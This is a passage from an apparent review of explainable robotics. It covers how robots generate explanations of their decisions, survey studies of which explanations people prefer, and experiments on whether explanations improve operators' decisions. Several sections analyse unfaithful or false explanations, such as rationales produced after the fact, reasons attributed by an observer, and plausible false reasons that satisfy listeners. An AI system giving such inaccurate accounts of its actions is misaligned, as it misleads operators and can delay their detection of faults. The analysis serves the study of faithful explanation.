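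Korpan and colleagues tested the software on a simulated robot that drove to 230 destinations on an office floor of 60 by 90 metres. The software explained 107,902 decisions, taking under 3 ms each on average. It gave nearly 32,000 different answers to "Why did you do that?", at roughly a sixth-grade reading level. The researchers set the boundaries between phrases by looking through thousands of decisions. They left tests with people for later.

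### Chances of success

WHY reports preferences, and the robot it explains does not predict where a move will lead. A robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards) does have something like a prediction. For each action in each situation, it learns a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward that gives later rewards less weight. An explanation such as "I went left because the Q-value was −0.181" may be faithful, but it is useless to almost everyone. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) proposed giving the probability of completing the task instead, and compared three ways of estimating it.

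The first is to remember everything. The robot counts how often it took an action in a given situation, and divides the number of times this was part of a successful attempt by the total. The second method learns the probability in a separate table, which the robot updates after every step:

> P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

In this formula s and a are the current situation and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, α sets the speed of learning, and φ is 1 if the robot has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The third method needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value directly:

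> P̂ = (1 − σ)(½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1), limited to between 0 and 1

R is the reward for finishing, and σ is the chance that a move goes astray.

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 simulated robots, for 300 attempts each, to cross a floor of six rooms. They used the remembered counts as the baseline. With reliable moves, the conversion from Q-values typically differed from the baseline by 8 to 10 percentage points, and the separate table by 10 to 13. When 10% of moves were random, the gaps were 7 to 8 points for the conversion and 12 to 13 for the table. The baseline also has a weakness, because it still counts failures from the robot's early attempts long after the robot has learned to avoid them.

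The separate table is a clear example of an explanation produced alongside the decision. The robot chooses actions using Q-values, so an engineer could delete the table of probabilities without changing a single move. "I went right because that has a 70% chance of success" may give an honest estimate, but that estimate is not why the robot went right.

Converting the Q-value avoids this problem, since a higher Q-value always gives a percentage at least as high. The explanation then ranks actions as the robot did, but the percentage is unreliable. In these experiments a reward lost 10% of its value for each move of delay, so each extra move lowers the estimate by about 2.3 percentage points, even for a robot that never fails. Such a robot with ten moves left would report a 77% chance of success. An operator deciding whether to override it could easily read that as a nearly one-in-four risk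 of failure.

During training, the robots also chose actions partly at random, favouring those with higher Q-values. If a robot explained such a choice by the action's high chance of success, it would sometimes be describing an action that was less likely to succeed than an alternative.

In a harder task, a simulated arm sorted six objects using a camera. Its suggested explanation gave grabbing an object a 59% chance of success and moving left a 38% chance. Cruz and colleagues do not compare either figure with how often the arm then succeeded. As a proof of concept, they also tried explanations on a physical robot with one user. One of these explanations converted a Q-value of 0.744 to 95.8%, but their formula gives 93.6%.

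An estimate of success is more useful to an engineer if it comes with a list of what is going wrong. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich start from the assumptions behind a robot's decision-making software, such as the assumption that its gripper can grip the blocks. A programmer writes a checker for each assumption, and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) learns to predict success from the checkers' results.

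Their simulated robot sets a table with coloured blocks. The explanation lists the violated assumptions, the chance of success, and what that chance would be if one assumption changed. In one trial the chance was about 0.05, and would have been 0.75 if the assumption called "setup grippable" had held. An engineer can use this to decide where to look first. But the explanation only covers whether the robot is likely to succeed, so someone who asks why it flipped a block instead of moving it would learn little.

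The figure of 0.75 also needs care, because the software gets it by flipping one input to the prediction model, without simulating a world in which the robot can grip the block. In such a world, other checks would probably change too, including the one for whether the robot is holding anything. The model was trained on only 47 trials, which may not have included this combination of inputs. According to the text, the chance in the example later rose to 0.75 because the assumption had become true, but the explanation printed for that moment still lists the assumption as violated. Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves and acknowledge that they already knew what the assumption names meant.

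### Steps that a plan requires

Robots that plan a sequence of steps can also report how each step helps later ones. Many explanation generators look for *causal links*, where one step produces a condition that a later step needs, and join the two steps with "in order to". Lindner and Olz describe a robot that must serve a coke and also keep the fridge stocked. The fridge holds one can, so the robot can refill it only when it is empty. A generator based on causal links would therefore output that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge.

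The distinction between necessary and merely possible steps, which explained the robot's apology, also solves this problem. The software reverses one fact just before a step, then checks whether the robot could still reach its goal with that step, and perhaps others, deleted. If the fridge had still contained a coke, the robot could have skipped the refill, so the software can report that the empty fridge made the refill necessary.

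The result depends on how someone states the robot's goal. If the goal is to get a chair out of the office, the chair's presence there requires the robot to move it, but if the goal is to have a chair in the hallway, the same fact only enables the move. An observer could not see this difference by watching the robot carry the chair.

Lindner and Olz ran the method on a physical robot that asks someone to open a laboratory door, drives through, and asks them to close it so that noise doesn't disturb the office. Generating the explanations took 120 ms. The check can become very slow for long plans because the number of ways to delete steps doubles with each added step.

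The method can miss a reason because it only deletes steps from the existing plan instead of making a new one. Suppose a corridor is blocked and the robot goes through a courtyard instead. If the corridor were clear, the planner would send the robot down it. But no subset of the courtyard steps leads down the corridor, so by this definition the blockage did not require the detour. It didn't enable the detour either, since the robot could have crossed the courtyard anyway. The explanation would therefore leave out the blockage, which is what a bystander would want to know about. The removal test would find it because it plans again with the corridor clear.

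An explanation of a plan can also be no better than the planner's description of the world. The paper's description of the laboratory task lists being in the office as the only condition for driving into the lab. It omits the condition that the door be open, presumably through a slip in the write-up. A robot that actually planned from that description would drive at a closed door, and a faithful explanation would show that the planner had no condition requiring the door to be open.

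### Rules inferred from a camera image

Programmers wrote the rules, Advisors and planning models in these systems, so an engineer can look them up. In CORE, the 2026 system by Ravichandran and colleagues, a vision-language model writes the rules instead, each as a spatial term and an object, such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign). Other software finds the sign in the image, marks the area around it as unsafe, and projects that area onto a floor map with 20 cm squares. The software counts the safe and unsafe observations for each square, and the safety filter treats a square as safe if at least half of its observations were safe.

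An engineer can follow this chain backwards. Comparing the command that entered the filter with the one that left it shows whether the filter intervened. The map shows which boundary made it intervene, and the rule and image show why that boundary exists. For a person in the corridor, the chain shortens to "I stopped because there's a wet-floor sign ahead."

The system behaved correctly in 57 of 60 simulated trials. The filter enforced every correct rule it received, and all three failures happened earlier in the chain. The model twice failed to identify a hazard in time, and the software once put an unsafe area in the wrong place. The success rate over 30 trials on a physical four-legged robot was 86.6%, and most failures came from objects that the software had missed or put in the wrong place.

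These failures would produce different explanations. When noise in the depth camera creates an obstacle that isn't there, the robot can still report it faithfully, as with the false reading from the polished floor. When the model misses a row of traffic cones, the robot drives into the closed area, the filter makes no change, and the only faithful explanation is that no rule was in force. To find the fault, an engineer needs the earlier images and the rules that the model wrote for them.

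The current rule can also come from an earlier image. In the tests, the chosen model took 4.1 seconds to process each image, while the robot issued a new command every 0.1 seconds, so about 40 commands relied on rules from the same image. An explanation that pairs the current rule with the current image may therefore cite a sign that wasn't in the image used to generate the rule.

The model also writes a justification before it gives its rules. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed this step, its accuracy on a set of 100 images fell from 91% to 61% for safe areas and from 85% to 77% for unsafe ones. Writing the justification evidently helps the model choose rules, but the result doesn't show that any particular sentence of the justification led to a particular rule. The researchers did not set out to test the text as an explanation.

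### Keeping a record

People can explain a robot's past action, such as a stop last week, only if the robot stored the relevant data. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes TRACE, a system that records every decision. Each record contains the objects the robot detected, the sensors that detected each one, the action, the alternatives, a rationale, and the conditions under which the robot would have acted differently.

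In one example, a simulated warehouse robot stops for a worker with the rationale "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70." The record also includes "Would SLOW if distance ≥ 2.0m" and "Would CONTINUE if collision_risk < 0.2". Together, these lines contain almost everything a short explanation needs: a sensory cue, a predicted outcome, and the thresholds for two foils, slowing and continuing.

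Temel reports 98.6% evidence traceability over 500 simulated decision cycles, meaning that nearly every factor in a decision had a documented link to a sensor reading. The scores were 99.0% for a continuous record and 98.1% for decisions with an action, alternatives and a rationale all on file.

The fault rates Temel set in the simulation largely determined these results. They were 3% for corrupted evidence links, 2% for missing causal connections, 2% for cut-off rationales and 2.5% for missing counterfactual conditions, so the scores were bound to be high. The paper compares TRACE's traceability with 30–35% for SHAP and 25–30% for LIME, another method that scores a model's inputs. Temel estimated those figures from what the methods are designed to do, without running either.

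Some of the figures also contradict each other. Temel writes that 23 of the 500 records could not be fully reconstructed, which would make the score 95.4%, not 98.1%. The 2% of cut-off rationales and the 2.5% of missing conditions would together account for about 23 failures. One scenario scores 96.6%, although 100 pass-or-fail cycles can only give a whole-number percentage. The continuity scores for the five scenarios average 99.8%, but the paper's overall figure is 99.0%.

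Even correct scores would measure only whether the records are complete. If a robot recorded "pedestrian detected" as its rationale for every stop, including those with no pedestrian, this would not lower its reconstructability score. A better test would check whether lines such as "Would SLOW if distance ≥ 2.0m" are true. An engineer could move the simulated worker to 2.1 m, run the decision again and see whether the robot slows. Temel does not report doing this.

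At ten decisions per second, complete records would also take up 70 to 175 MB per robot per hour. Temel suggests keeping full records for 24 hours, then keeping them only for flagged decisions and summarizing the rest. Someone who complains a week later about a stop that nobody flagged would get an explanation based on a summary.

TRACE can work with learned components only if they expose their intermediate results, such as detected objects and candidate actions. A policy that maps images directly to motor commands may have no such results to record.

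### Policies that write their own reasons

Some VLAs write a reasoning trace, which an engineer can at least log. Two driving models combine this text with an action in different ways. Alpamayo writes one sentence, called a "chain of causation", that connects something on the road to a driving decision. A separate action generator uses that sentence and the information the network has extracted from the camera images to produce the car's path. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then codes for short movements in a single stream of tokens, the small units that language models read and write, without a separate generator.

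In both designs the text comes before the action, so it can influence the action. It doesn't have to, because the part of the network that produces the action also has access to the images. If a cyclist is visible, the car may brake for the cyclist whether or not the text mentions one. Testing whether the text influences the action requires changing the text and checking whether the action changes, and researchers have done this with both models.

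The origin of the training text is another reason for caution. Recordings of robot demonstrations usually contain images and movements but no reasons, so someone has to add them later. In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to add reasons to DROID, a large collection of robot-arm demonstrations. Their method, ARC, gives the model the instruction, the video and the recorded actions. The model first describes the whole episode and lists conditions for tracking its progress. It then writes traces for selected moments, which cover the current state, why it matters, the intended effect, the next action and what to avoid, among other things. The finished set covers about 75,000 episodes.

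These traces record an observer's account of the cause, although they look like good explanations, with a cue, a predicted outcome and often a constraint. Whoever controlled the arm may have reached for the mug first because it was closer, or for no reason at all, and the model generates a reason that fits the video. The model's input also includes the rest of the episode, so the "intended effect" may just be what happened next. The *Frogger* players whom Ehsan and colleagues recorded were at least explaining their own moves.

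Training on such text can greatly improve a robot's performance. On physical tasks that required reasoning or many steps, ARC raised the success rate of an existing VLA, π0.5, by 82.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the method as a whole works, but a robot's performance can improve even if its text is not faithful.

Training on matching traces and actions was not enough to make this VLA depend on the text. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave it conflicting traces for the same image, its predicted actions hardly changed. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action, and added a penalty for staying close to that action:

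> penalty = max(0, m − D)²

D is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions, and m is the difference at which the penalty disappears. A larger world-action model did not need this penalty, because its actions already changed with the trace.

The penalty only teaches the VLA to do something other than the demonstrated action. If the demonstration moves right and the false trace calls for a move left, moving up avoids the penalty just as well as moving left. The VLA presumably learns what the words mean from the other 95% of the examples, where trace and action agree. Even so, an action can depend on a trace without following it in the way a reader would expect.

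When the robot is running, an external vision-language model writes the VLA's traces from the instruction and the current camera images, because the researchers found the VLA's language component less reliable at writing traces than at using them. In one demonstration, the external model updated the trace about once a second, while the robot received 15 commands a second. An engineer can log each trace, change it and run the robot again. But the VLA also receives the images directly, so a trace can accurately record what the external model passed on and still omit the cue that determined the movement.

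## Surveys and rating studies: what people say they want to be told

Researchers usually find out which explanations people prefer by asking them. In a typical study, volunteers read about a robot's action or watch a video of it, then rate one or more explanations on a numerical scale. These studies are cheap enough that researchers can compare many wordings with hundreds of people. Most of the volunteers are members of the public or university staff and students, and most of the robots do household tasks, so the results apply better to end-users than to operators or engineers.

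### Beliefs, goals and both together

In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) described a household robot to 468 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding what the robot did. For example, the explanation for "The robot prepared a meal" was "It was close to a usual mealtime."

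That explanation gives a belief that prompted the action. Others gave the robot's goal, or both a belief and a goal, and a baseline only restated the action. Participants saw seven explanations of each type, so the total score for a type could range from 7 to 49. The median total was 42 for the combined explanations, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. The combined explanations scored highest or tied for highest for 64% of participants.

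The gap between beliefs and goals was not statistically significant. Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's baseline total from their other totals, to remove any general tendency to rate explanations highly, and beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. But subtracting the same number from two scores leaves the gap between them unchanged. The new result probably comes from the change in the test, which now compared three scores instead of four.

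A belief corresponds roughly to a sensory cue, and a goal to a predicted outcome. Some examples from *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), which sorted the explanations people expect from robots into categories, show that the match is loose. "The fridge was empty" is a cue because it reports something the robot perceived. "Because the robot knows the users temperature preferences" is a belief, but it refers to stored knowledge and does not require a sensor reading at the time of the action. An explanation that cites the usual mealtime is similar, since the robot would need a clock and some record of when the household eats.

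Goals match predicted outcomes less well, because a robot can pursue a goal it expects to miss. A prediction about the foil, such as "at full speed I could not stop in time", isn't a goal. It would count as a belief about the future under Kopecka and colleagues' scheme.

Constraints have no category of their own. "My distance rule caps my speed" could express a belief about what is allowed or a goal of keeping clear of people. The closest evidence comes from *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024), in which Eder, Konczol and colleagues compared explanations for robot navigation. People generally gave explanations that cited a constraint high ratings on every factor measured, and gave apologetic ones low ratings. For a robot that slows down in a corridor, this favours naming the distance rule over apologising for the delay.

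### Which people rated explanations higher

Kopecka and colleagues also looked for links between participants' ratings and their attitudes and traits. Participants who considered the robot more rational gave higher scores to explanations that cited beliefs, goals or both, but not to restatements. Those who considered it more autonomous gave higher scores only to explanations that included a belief. Those with a positive attitude towards the robot gave higher scores to every type of explanation, including restatements. Enjoyment of effortful thinking had no detectable link with the ratings, although the researchers had expected people who enjoy it to favour beliefs.

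Some people also explain behaviour mainly by a person's character, while others look at how the person and the situation interact. Those who look at the interaction gave higher scores to the combined explanations, which seems natural, since these cover both the robot's aim and its circumstances.

These effects are small compared with the effect of content. Going from the bottom to the top of the seven-point rationality scale adds about 5 points to the expected total for beliefs, whereas the median for beliefs was 18 points above that for restatements. The direction of influence is also unclear, because participants judged the robot's rationality after reading all 28 explanations, and the better explanations may have made the robot seem more rational.

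Anxiety about the robot went with lower scores for all three kinds of reason once the baseline had been subtracted. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that anxious people did not want to engage with the robot's reasoning, but their regression results indicate that most of the adjusted effect comes from anxious people being more tolerant of empty explanations. Each extra point of anxiety went with a drop of only 0.34 in the unadjusted total for beliefs but a rise of 1.02 in the total for restatements, and neither change was significant by itself. On this evidence, a designer would probably gain little by wording explanations differently for anxious users.

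### When the listener already knows the goal

Goals did far worse in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025). A belief-desire-intention robot runs software that explicitly stores its beliefs about the world, its goals and the plans it has committed to. The researchers recruited 33 people from academic institutions, showed them a picture of a robot in a kitchen, and described up to six situations in words. In an example from the paper, the user asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The cups are on a table close to the robot, but it goes to the dishwasher first.

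For each situation, participants rated six explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The sentences in this table are examples for the dishwasher case, not the questionnaire's wording.

| Content | Illustration | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Key conditions behind the action | "The dishwasher is closed, and I can't open it while holding cups." | 4.38 |
| Key conditions and a redundant action | The same, plus "Then I will drive to the table." | 4.06 |
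| Many current beliefs | "The dishwasher is closed, the cups are on the table, my gripper is empty…" | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | "I will open the dishwasher, fetch the cups, load them…" | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | "I am clearing the table." | 1.59 |
| The action alone | "I am going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the goal scored barely higher than a restatement of the action. In Kopecka and colleagues' survey, goals had a median total of 36, or about 5 out of 7 per explanation. The most likely reason for the difference is that the person in the dishwasher example gave the order and so already knows the goal, while Kopecka and colleagues' participants saw only an action and may not have known its goal. The format may also have widened the gap, because Wang and colleagues showed all six explanations of an action to the same person, who could compare them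 and rate the weak ones lower.

Restatements came last in both surveys, but an earlier study of a social robot, *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020), found that stating the action had similar effects to giving a reason for it, and that combining the two did more to justify the behaviour. The researchers measured how understandable and desirable the behaviour seemed, rather than how useful the explanation was. The results may also differ because a social robot's movements can be hard to identify, so naming the action can tell people something they could not see.

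### When people want an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos and said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos, listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), cover ordinary successes, errors, inabilities, suboptimal actions, uncertainty, violations of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. Explaining why the robot acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations. In a news item from his doctoral training centre, *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (STAI CDT, 2024), Wachowiak adds that in many scenarios people valued explanations above apologies or a simple statement of what had happened.

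Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant link between the responses people preferred and personal factors such as their attitude to robots. Kopecka and colleagues found that attitude affected ratings, but the effect disappeared once they subtracted the baseline. The two results are compatible if people who like robots rate everything more generously but have the same preferences as other people.

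Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate how surprising each action was, from 1 to 5, and to say whether they wanted it explained. Across 120 answers, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The interval may be too narrow, because the answers came from only 33 people and the analysis appears to treat them as independent.

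Wang and colleagues recommend explaining surprising actions, but people often wanted explanations even when they weren't very surprised. If the regression used the scale as printed, its coefficients imply that someone who was "not at all surprised" would want an explanation 42% of the time, rising to 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at 3. These percentages probably don't apply to routine work, because Wang and colleagues chose every action for being likely to be unexpected. The videos of ordinary success are better evidence that a robot can stay quiet when nothing has gone wrong.

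To detect surprise, Wang and colleagues give the robot a list N(a) of the actions a person would expect to follow action a. If aᵢ is the current action and aᵢ₊₁ the next one, the rule is:

> if aᵢ₊₁ is not in N(aᵢ), explain aᵢ₊₁ and add it to N(aᵢ)

A programmer can start the list with common pairs, such as opening a door and then driving through it. The robot can also keep a separate list for each person, because a user who told it to clean the kitchen will expect it to drive there, but a housemate may not.

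The rule treats a sequence as familiar after one explanation. For the hospital robot, this would be a serious weakness. The first time the robot stops for a person, it explains the stop and adds "stop" to the actions expected after "drive forward". If it stops a week later in an empty corridor because of a false reading from the polished floor, it says nothing, although this stop is far more surprising. A list that also recorded the reason for each stop would avoid this.

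The algorithm as printed also has a gap, because it compares neighbouring actions within a single plan and never checks the plan's first action. In the dishwasher example, the first action in the plan to open the dishwasher is probably the drive towards it, which is the action that confused the user.

When the rule triggers an explanation, a second algorithm assembles the content. It collects the conditions attached to the larger plans that the current plan serves, then lists the coming actions up to the first one that changes any of those conditions. In the example, the explanation is that the dishwasher door is closed and the robot is going to open it. The robot checks such conditions when it chooses a plan, so the explanation draws on the robot's own decision procedure. Wang and colleagues ran the software in a simulated household, but they did not ask anyone to rate its output, nor did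 they check whether the actions it flagged were the ones people found surprising.

### Content, length and timing after a failure

The content people want also depends on what they have just seen. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), Han and Yanco showed 372 people a video of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants did not know this. In the video's six versions, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it while repeatedly pointing an arm towards it, and in each case it either shook its head or did not.

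In all six versions, people wanted an explanation of why the robot had failed. When it shook its head without moving its arm, they also wanted to know why it had disobeyed. When it kept moving its arm, they asked what it was trying to do, and when it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. The cause was the same every time, but the robot's movements suggested different foils. "The cup is just beyond my reach" would correct the impression of disobedience and explain the arm movements. But someone who saw no movement might still wonder whether the robot had tried.

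In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Yanco and Phillips (2021) used the same scenario and asked 366 participants what form an explanation should take. Participants wanted a concise summary, given in context and much as a human would give it, and wanted the robot to answer only a few follow-up questions.

An explanation can be concise without being as short as possible. People seem to welcome a second fact if it helps them understand the action, and to like the explanation somewhat less if it doesn't. In Kopecka and colleagues' survey, the combined explanations contained more than the others and scored highest. In Wang and colleagues' survey, adding an unnecessary action lowered the mean rating by about 0.3, although they report no significance test for that difference.

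*Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Nair, Rossi and Rossi, appears to support short explanations more directly, but its evidence is weak. Participants saw clips from four videos of robots moving or folding cloth. They put the clips in order, for up to 6 points, and answered questions about the robot's intention, for up to 2. One group saw no captions. The others saw short or detailed captions, which appeared either throughout the task or only as alerts about a failure or change of plan.

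The group shown short captions throughout the task had the highest average score, 7.19 out of 8. Detailed captions used as alerts came second at 6.73, only slightly above the 6.63 for no captions. Short alerts averaged 5.95 and detailed captions throughout averaged 5.75. None of the differences was statistically significant. After exclusions, the groups had between 6 and 21 people. The paper's t-tests compare videos rather than captions.

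The captions also gave no reasons for the actions. A short one read "Folding the cloth", and its detailed counterpart was "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". Kopecka and colleagues would have classed both as restatements. One advantage of the study over the surveys is that putting clips in order tests whether people followed the action, regardless of whether they liked the caption.

In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), people found explanations more understandable and more timely when the robot gave them before a failure instead of after it. The robot must predict a failure to explain it in advance, so a predicted outcome is more useful in a warning than in an account of a past failure.

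People also prefer words when they meet the robot in person. Ngo (2024) had a robot explain four kinds of failure in a block-moving task using head movements, either alone or with arm gestures, projected images or speech. Participants preferred speech to the non-verbal explanations.

### What a high rating measures

Kopecka and colleagues took the explanations in their survey from a tree of goals, beliefs and actions that they drew up for an imaginary robot cooking a meal. If a real robot had started cooking because of a faulty timer but given the usual mealtime as its reason, participants would have had no grounds for rating the explanation lower. Similarly, the people who watched Baxter fail did not know that the cup was out of reach, so "my arm motor has overheated" might have satisfied them just as well.

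Ratings measure how much an explanation appeals to people, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one unless something in the scene contradicts it. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same action and giving one group a true explanation and the other an equally fluent false one. Kopecka and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Nair and colleagues did not include false explanations.

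Some evidence suggests that much of an explanation's effect comes from its plausibility. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, studied "phantom costs", the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when they can't make sense of someone's behaviour. They suggest that people imagine these costs when an explanation is both insufficient and implausible. If so, a convincing false explanation could remove the suspicion as effectively as a true one.

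How people respond to an explanation can depend on which robot gives it, as well as on its content. In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025), participants watched a robot fail, and half of them heard it explain why. The explanation significantly improved people's opinions of Furhat, a talking head with a projected face, especially if the researchers had led them to expect little of it. Explanations from Pepper, a humanoid robot with arms and a wheeled base, made hardly any difference. A designer who tested an explanation on only one of these robots could easily misjudge how well it works.

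People can also expect explanations that would be false of any existing robot. One of the expected explanations in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* was "The robot was fed up of being inside". A robot that said this might meet its listener's expectations, but it would be citing a feeling that played no part in choosing the action.

An appealing explanation can be a disadvantage for an operator. In the 2020 study of a social robot, every type of explanation made the behaviour seem more desirable as well as more understandable. That is welcome if the behaviour was right, but if the robot has stopped because of a fault, an operator who hears a sensible-sounding reason may be slower to report the fault.

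## Controlled experiments: whether explanations improve what people do

A person can like an explanation and still make the wrong choice after hearing it. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers can give people a task with right and wrong answers, vary what the robot tells them, and count how many answers they get right. The task might be helping a stuck robot, finding a broken part, or deciding whether to follow a robot's advice.

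Experiments with operators often measure *compliance*, the share of a robot's recommendations that people follow. Compliance alone cannot show whether people made good decisions. Suppose a robot is right 80% of the time, and an operator follows 80% of its recommendations, chosen at random. The operator follows good advice 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and rejects bad advice 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and so is right 68% of the time. An operator who followed every recommendation would be right 80% of the time.

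A useful measure therefore separates *correct compliance*, following the robot when it is right, from *over-reliance*, following it when it is wrong. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) advises researchers to combine a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as reliance or compliance. That is a sensible minimum, but a single compliance figure still counts good and bad decisions together.

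### Operators: whether to believe a scout

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, built an online game in which a person and a simulated robot search a town together. The robot scans each of eight buildings and reports whether it seems safe. The person then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on or removing the gear takes about 30 seconds, but entering a dangerous building without it is fatal and forces the team to restart the town.

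The robot has a sensor for chemical and other weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone for overhearing conversations. It cannot observe danger directly, so it uses a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It assigns a probability to each threat, updates it with every sensor reading, and chooses the report with the best expected result for the person's health and the time taken. Software fills in sentence templates with parts of this calculation. One template gives the sensor readings, another gives the probability behind the assessment, and a third gives a predicted outcome, such as the chance of injury without protective gear. The sentences are faithful to the robot's decision because they are built from the same readings and numbers it uses to decide.

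Half of the robots in the experiment were always right. The other half had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes reported that a dangerous building was safe. The faulty robots' explanations could still warn the person, because the microphone might contradict the camera. Suppose one building in four holds gunmen, and the robot assumes that its camera misses them 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects no gunmen, the robot's estimate of the chance that they are present falls from 25% to 9%. If the microphone then picks up a conversation that is four times as likely when gunmen are present, the estimate rises to 29%. The robot may still report that the building is safe, but with 71% confidence instead of 91%.

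If the camera is blind, the clear picture provides no information about gunmen, and the true chance that they are present is 57%. The robot's figure of 71% is then badly wrong, though it accurately reports what the robot computed. The figure can still help a person who has noticed that trouble often follows the robot's low figures.

Wang, Pynadath and Hill recruited 220 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and analysed data from 202 of them. Each person completed three missions with one of eight robots, which differed in ability and in what they added to their assessments. These are the averages for the faulty robot:

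| Added to the assessment | Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | Successful missions | Correct decisions | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Readings from two sensors | 4.28 | 43.0% | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Readings from three sensors | 6.07 | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% |
| Confidence in the assessment | 6.15 | 97.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% |

Confidence statements raised the share of correct decisions by 20 percentage points, and readings from all three sensors raised it by 15. Both increases were statistically significant. Readings from only the weapons sensor and the camera made no significant difference to decisions, although they were real sensory cues that the robot had used.

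The two-sensor explanation failed because a faulty camera reports no gunmen whether or not any are there. Even someone who realized the camera was broken could not tell which buildings needed the gear. The microphone supplied a cue that differed between safe and dangerous buildings. A cue can therefore be faithful, and even determine the robot's decision, without helping people catch the robot's mistakes.

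The microphone is the most likely reason for the improvement from two sensors to three, but it was not the only change. Wang, Pynadath and Hill ran the two-sensor version first, saw that it had not helped, and then recruited new people for the other two explanations. They also removed a redundant sentence about the protective gear from the new versions.

Missing data are a bigger concern, because all the incomplete records came from groups that received explanations. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the same experiment without the two-sensor groups and gives the size of each group. With the faulty robot, 19 of the 25 people assigned to the confidence group remained, as did 18 of the 25 assigned to the three-sensor group. If less careful people were more likely to drop out, the explanations would look better than they were. This probably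 doesn't account for the whole effect. If the missing people had done only as well as those who received no explanation (72%), the averages would still be about 87% for confidence and 83% for three sensors.

With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. People made correct decisions 93.4% of the time without an explanation, 93.0% with three sensor readings and 87.8% with confidence statements. The last figure may be lower by chance, but hearing a confidence below 100% could also have led people to reject good advice.

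### Better decisions or more obedience

With the faulty robot, explanations that improved decisions also went with higher compliance, which might suggest that people had simply become more obedient. In the 2016 analysis, however, only the robot's ability had a significant overall effect on compliance; the type of explanation did not (p = 0.466). *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a later account of the experiment, nevertheless lists compliance among the outcomes affected by both.

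The published averages allow a rough estimate of how people responded to good and bad advice separately. Let q be the share of recommendations that are right, a the share of right ones that people follow, and b the share of wrong ones that they follow. Since there are only two choices at each building, rejecting wrong advice is always correct:

> compliance = qa + (1 − q)b
>
> correct decisions = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

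Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

> b = ½ + (compliance − correct decisions) / 2(1 − q)

The faulty robot was wrong 16.7% of the time, so q is about 0.833. Without an explanation, b = 0.5 + (0.742 − 0.719)/0.333, or about 57%.

The same calculation works for a later experiment, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), in which 61 students at a US military school each completed eight missions of 15 buildings. The researchers told them they would work with a new robot for each mission. Every robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings, and half of the robots stated their confidence. Confidence statements raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 85.1%, but this time they lowered compliance, from 89.3% to 78.9%.

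These are the estimates for both experiments:

| Experiment and explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, none | 78% | 57% |
| 2016, two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| 2016, three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| 2016, confidence | 96% | 28% |
| 2018, none | 86% | about 100% |
| 2018, confidence | 90% | 35% |

Confidence statements raised compliance by about 10 points in one experiment and lowered it by about 10 in the other, but over-reliance fell sharply in both. People also followed more of the good advice. On these estimates, the explanations did more than make people obedient, which the compliance figures alone would not show.

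The estimates are approximate because they assume that every group encountered the robot's errors at the same rate. That may not be true of the 2016 study, where teams that failed had to search the town again. For the 2018 students who received no explanation, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, which is impossible, so the published averages do not fit the assumptions exactly. Researchers with the original logs could count both kinds of decision directly.

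The two groups may have had different baselines because their mistakes had different consequences. In the 2016 study, an unprotected person who met a threat died and the team had to start again. In the 2018 study, the penalty was three minutes. People facing the harsher penalty seem to have become suspicious of good advice as well as bad, while the students kept following the robot. Explanations improved how both groups behaved.

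### Explanations that say little

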